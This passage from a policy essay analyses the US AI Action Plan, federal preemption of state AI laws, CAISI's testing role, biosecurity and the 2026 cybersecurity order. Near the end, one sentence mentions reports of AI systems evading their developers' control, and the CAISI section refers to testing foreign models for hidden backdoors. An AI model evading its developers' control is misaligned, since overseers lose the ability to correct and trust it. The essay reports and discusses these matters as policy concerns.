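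PJM had its own plan to cut power to large users that lacked matching new generation. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. The operators filed new proposals on November 16, some of which would have large users bring their own generating capacity. For now, a household's protection depends largely on its state.

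### Builders and displaced workers

Data-center developers need enough electricians as well as quick permits. Kratsios said that the head of a company building Stargate, a giant data-center project in Texas, had told him the company was flying in electricians from more than 40 states. He expected the Departments of Labor and Education and the National Science Foundation to help train more people for such work.

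Girishankar supported training but expected demand for workers to exceed what it could supply in the near term, so he wanted a new approach to immigration. He did not say what it should be. The length of training supports his view, since an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Flying workers between states also does not increase the total number available.

Allen told Kratsios that people outside Washington and Silicon Valley mostly want to know what AI will do to their jobs. Kratsios talked about electricians, small businesses that struggle to find staff, and AI education in schools. He did not say what the government would do for someone who loses a job to AI.

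According to Luck's assessment, the plan includes dedicated funding for displaced workers and a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effects on jobs. He called the hub laudable, but thought the measures as a whole were "limited in scope" compared with the likely disruption. Retraining programs have a mixed record, so he wanted more money and more careful design. He also wanted the government to learn which occupations were most at risk, especially where job losses would hit particular places hard, as losses from trade and automation had.

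A year later, the Wilson Center's audit found little of that training. The construction boom is unlikely to make up for the shortfall, because an accountant cannot quickly become an electrician and many of the building jobs end when the site is finished.

Shivakumar made a similar complaint about self-driving laboratories, on which Canada was outspending the United States. He thought these labs could speed up the discovery of materials for clean energy and advanced manufacturing, and he wanted sustained federal investment in the shared computing and data they need.

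## Deregulation, state laws and security testing

The administration wanted to remove state AI laws and speed up permits, but it had far less power over state legislatures than over federal land. Aalok Mehta, director of CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center, thought it was attacking state rules before it had federal ones to replace them. Government testing of advanced models for dangerous abilities had begun under Biden, and the plan gave it a larger role. CSIS analysts disagreed about how serious those dangers are.

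### Two ways to press the states

Weeks before the plan came out, Congress dropped a moratorium on state AI laws from the administration's main budget bill. One draft would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Action Plan recommends two narrower measures. Agencies that award discretionary AI funding would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would check whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934, the law behind federal regulation of telephone and broadcast companies.

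The plan also directs the federal government not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but it does not define a prudent law. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told StateScoop, a news site on state technology policy, that the moratorium was bad but at least clear. He called the plan's funding test "an arbitrary standard" that could put any discretionary grant at risk. The text is narrower than that, covering only AI-related programs, but it gives the officials who apply it a lot of discretion.

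At the July 30 CSIS event, Allen asked Kratsios whether the administration was trying to do as much as the executive branch could. Kratsios called the two measures "pretty niche" and said the real solution required Congress and some bipartisan agreement. That seems right, because a state law on AI in hiring, for example, would rarely interfere with the FCC's work, and a state that receives little AI funding would not lose much if it were withheld.

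Kratsios argued for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, because a startup may struggle to comply with one law in California and another in Colorado, while a technology giant has enough lawyers to manage both. He wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in the industries they already oversee, with the Food and Drug Administration responsible for AI medical diagnostics and the Transportation Department for self-driving cars. He contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, which applies one set of rules across industries.

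His approach works well for a product with an obvious regulator, but less well for a general-purpose model that people use for medicine, law and programming, because no single agency is responsible for the model itself. Some of the state bills on advanced models are meant to address that gap.

### Mehta's case against the December order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that went well beyond the plan. It creates an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also takes steps to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" laws, including grants for broadband connections. The plan had covered only AI-related funding.

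The next day, Mehta published a critique of that order rather than of the Action Plan, although he saw the administration's two attempts to block state laws through Congress as part of the same approach. He agreed that preemption was a worthwhile goal. State privacy laws already impose heavy compliance costs on small businesses, and he expected AI laws to cause similar trouble in time. But he wanted Congress to pass federal rules together with preemption, and the order targets state laws now while promising a federal framework later.

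He made four objections:

- The order ignores what the public wants, which could deepen distrust of AI and slow its adoption.
- It responds to a false emergency, since there is little evidence that state laws have slowed AI development.
- It antagonizes state lawmakers, who are trying out ways to regulate a difficult technology, and it rests on uncertain legal arguments that would end up in court.
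- It weakens American diplomacy, because the United States cannot credibly ask other countries for uniform rules without having its own.

Mehta's evidence is strongest on the second point. States considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but only a little over 100 became law. The bills covered subjects as different as deepfakes, children's safety and advanced models, so a company that builds models would have to comply with only some of the resulting laws.

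Mehta cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Only 9 percent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible. This is a clear preference for rules, but it doesn't show whether people want them from their state or from Washington. A federal law that replaced state laws with serious safety rules of its own might satisfy most of the 80 percent.

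He also pointed to the Senate's vote of 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The margin probably overstates how firmly senators opposed preemption. According to StateScoop, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had considered supporting some version of the moratorium before she turned against it and the rest of the Senate followed. The moratorium also came without a federal framework, so the vote is better evidence for Mehta's position than for opposing preemption altogether.

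Daniel Castro, in *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, defended the order on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He argued that conflicting state rules were splitting the American market and that the administration was justified in stepping in while Congress failed to act. He thought the order was meant to make it harder for Congress to keep doing nothing. He also thought it was measured, because it leaves states free to legislate on child safety and their own purchasing, and calls for state laws to be evaluated on their merits.

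Castro and Mehta both wanted Congress to preempt state laws, but they disagreed about whether threatening the states would help. Mehta doubted that anyone should trust promises of future legislation, because Congress had been working on a general privacy law for more than 20 years. Castro thought pressure was the way to end the delay.

### What Congress has drafted

Congress has since produced serious drafts of a federal AI standard, including one that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in the House in June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft's main provisions would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and, in exchange, require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. A safety group complained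 that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft is close to what Mehta had asked for. He had suggested basing a federal law on emerging areas of agreement, such as model cards, in which developers describe their models, and scaling frameworks, which set out the safeguards developers will add as models become more capable.

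*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft from Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws. The draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models. The failed moratorium had offered the public no such protection in return for giving up state laws.

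It is unclear how much the December order contributed to these drafts, because worry about AI also grew sharply in 2026. Pressure had not led to a law by late September, when News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the November midterms.

Meanwhile, the administration continued to oppose state AI laws. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", or AI output that could lead to decisions disfavoring people. Colorado had already repealed the law. The repeal fits Mehta's view that states experiment and change course, though federal pressure may also have contributed.

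### "Woke AI" and reliability

The argument over discrimination also extends to Trump's order on "woke" AI. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts it with Biden's order, which warned that irresponsible uses of AI had deepened inequality and discrimination. Trump described Biden's concern with equity as a harmful ideology that held back AI development. The Action Plan likewise directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks.

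Lewis thought the order unnecessary, while Ian Reynolds, a postdoctoral fellow at CSIS's Futures Lab, asked how to achieve the reliable AI the administration said it wanted. In *Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up*, he argued that eliminating all bias is "an unreasonable goal". People write the text that models learn from and score the models' answers during later training, so human biases end up in the model.

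Reynolds thought reliability was more achievable, because researchers can measure it with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks in a particular field. His lab had tested models on foreign policy decisions and found that they differed in how readily they favored escalation. An agency that knew a model's tendency could choose a different one or ask for further training. He wanted the government to fund such tests, and he wanted universities and think tanks to help design them so that AI companies and federal agencies would not set the standard alone.

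This is more useful to a government buyer than a promise of neutrality, but it does not remove the political problem. Unlike an arithmetic benchmark, a foreign policy benchmark has no set of correct answers, so somebody has to decide how much escalation is too much. By Reynolds's own argument, the academics who decide will have biases too. Involving many kinds of institutions reduces that problem but does not eliminate it.

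### Testing for national security

The plan gives most of the government's own testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The center is to work with developers to test the most advanced American models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It is also to examine foreign models for hidden backdoors and Chinese censorship, help other agencies run their own tests, and take part in planning for AI failures. Allen told Kratsios that people in Washington had called the center everything from the most important agency in the world to one the government should abolish at once. He thought the plan was the administration's clearest statement that the center had a future.

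Kratsios wanted the center to focus on measurement science. He explained that testing a model for biological risk largely meant having an expert question it and study the answers. This takes a lot of skilled labor and is hard to reproduce elsewhere. He wanted NIST to develop methods that anyone could use, so that a bank, for example, could check whether a model might leak its customers' data. The government could also supply weapons experts from its national laboratories.

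He accused the Biden administration of being "manically obsessed" with existential risk, the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. He said the new plan covered such dangers but did not put them "front and center".

Measurement science and security testing support each other, but they also need the same staff. Developing a sound method can take years, while an agency testing a model before its release may have only weeks. A small center that does both may have to neglect one.

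### The biosecurity report and the budget

Allen and Georgia Adamson took up that problem in their August 2025 CSIS report on biosecurity. They praised the plan for treating biosecurity as a national security issue and considered its proposals "largely high-level" but a promising start. The proposals included requiring federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers.

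Adamson and Allen's main complaint was that the plan gave NIST and CAISI more to do while Trump's 2026 budget proposal would have cut NIST by $325 million, or nearly 30 percent, and eliminated almost 500 jobs. The administration justified the cut by saying that NIST had supported a "radical climate agenda". They expected CAISI to avoid the worst of the cuts because the plan relied on it so heavily. But they noted that companies already paid AI researchers far more than the government could, and that the budget also proposed cutting $18 billion from the National Institutes of Health and $3.6 billion from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

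They made three recommendations:

- Congress should fund NIST and CAISI in proportion to their new responsibilities.
- CAISI should test the most powerful biological design tools, which are AI models that help scientists design proteins or genetic sequences. The tests should cover tools from universities and nonprofits as well as companies, and CAISI should draw on other agencies and on allied countries' AI safety institutes.
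- OSTP and other agencies should plan a standardized system, assisted by AI, for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

The economic argument for the third recommendation is that screening costs money, so when each supplier sets its own standard, those that screen carefully can lose business to those that don't. A common standard would remove that disadvantage within the United States, although customers could still turn to foreign suppliers. The Wilson Center found that the plan's enforcement mechanisms had not appeared a year later, which suggests that even the less ambitious version has been slow.

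The second recommendation depends on the first because it adds work to an already small center. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November 2026, put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what Britain gives its equivalent. Adamson and Allen were right to worry about money, even if CAISI escaped the cuts.

### Are the risks imaginary?

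Lewis would probably not have made this a priority. He called AI risks "often imaginary" and compared them to the Doomsday Clock, which for 78 years has shown the world minutes from nuclear annihilation. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because governments have worked hard to prevent nuclear war and few people would call the danger imaginary.

Adamson and Allen based their concern partly on tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both reported that their own models were getting better at tasks relevant to biological weapons. AI companies may have reasons to exaggerate what their products can do, but a warning like this also invites regulation. Adamson and Allen also noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, usually an opponent of AI regulation, thought the biological risk deserved special attention, and that the first Trump administration had called biological threats among the most serious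 facing the country. Lewis wrote "often", so he may accept this risk, but he did not say which risks he considered real.

Kuntz was concerned with more ordinary failures. She wrote that AI systems make errors in any field, that experts can work out which kinds to expect, and that no user can responsibly ignore them. She wanted businesses, universities and agencies to spend part of their IT budgets on specialists who could find, measure and reduce the errors. Foundations could pay for tools to help individuals do the same.

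Her advice is sensible for a hospital or an army that wants to know whether a system works. But following it would be expensive for a small charity, and thousands of organizations would end up checking the same few models. Shared methods like those Kratsios wanted from NIST would make her proposal cheaper. Neither approach protects people from someone else's deliberate misuse of a model. For that, the government has to test the model or get its developer to do so.

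### The cybersecurity order and a shrinking window

Events in 2026 made Lewis's remark harder to defend, at least for cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company restricted access to trusted partners. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines.

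The order Trump signed on June 2 stopped well short of that. It sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days. Officials are also developing a classified test to decide which models have enough hacking ability to qualify.

In a CSIS commentary, Mehta and Lauryn Williams, deputy director of CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program, called the order "a tentative step in the right direction" but doubted that it would change much. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test models before release, so the order mainly extends access to more agencies. Mehta and Williams also thought the order's light touch could hurt the industry it was meant to help, because AI companies' high valuations depend on widespread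 use by a public that does not trust the technology.

The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) was more favorable, calling the order a "small but meaningful shift" because the White House now accepted that government can promote security. But the administration had accepted that a year earlier, when the Action Plan told CAISI to test advanced models with their developers. Mehta and Williams's assessment seems more accurate. Making testing compulsory would have been a larger change, and the administration chose not to do so. In September, after alarming reports of AI systems evading their developers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary agreement. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

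CAISI has struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has stopped publishing its research, including the kind of model evaluations that the Wilson Center had counted among the plan's few completed items. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

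Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could be true, but if the center does not publish its findings, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether anyone has altered them.

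In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Obernolte that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the center tests, has also asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.
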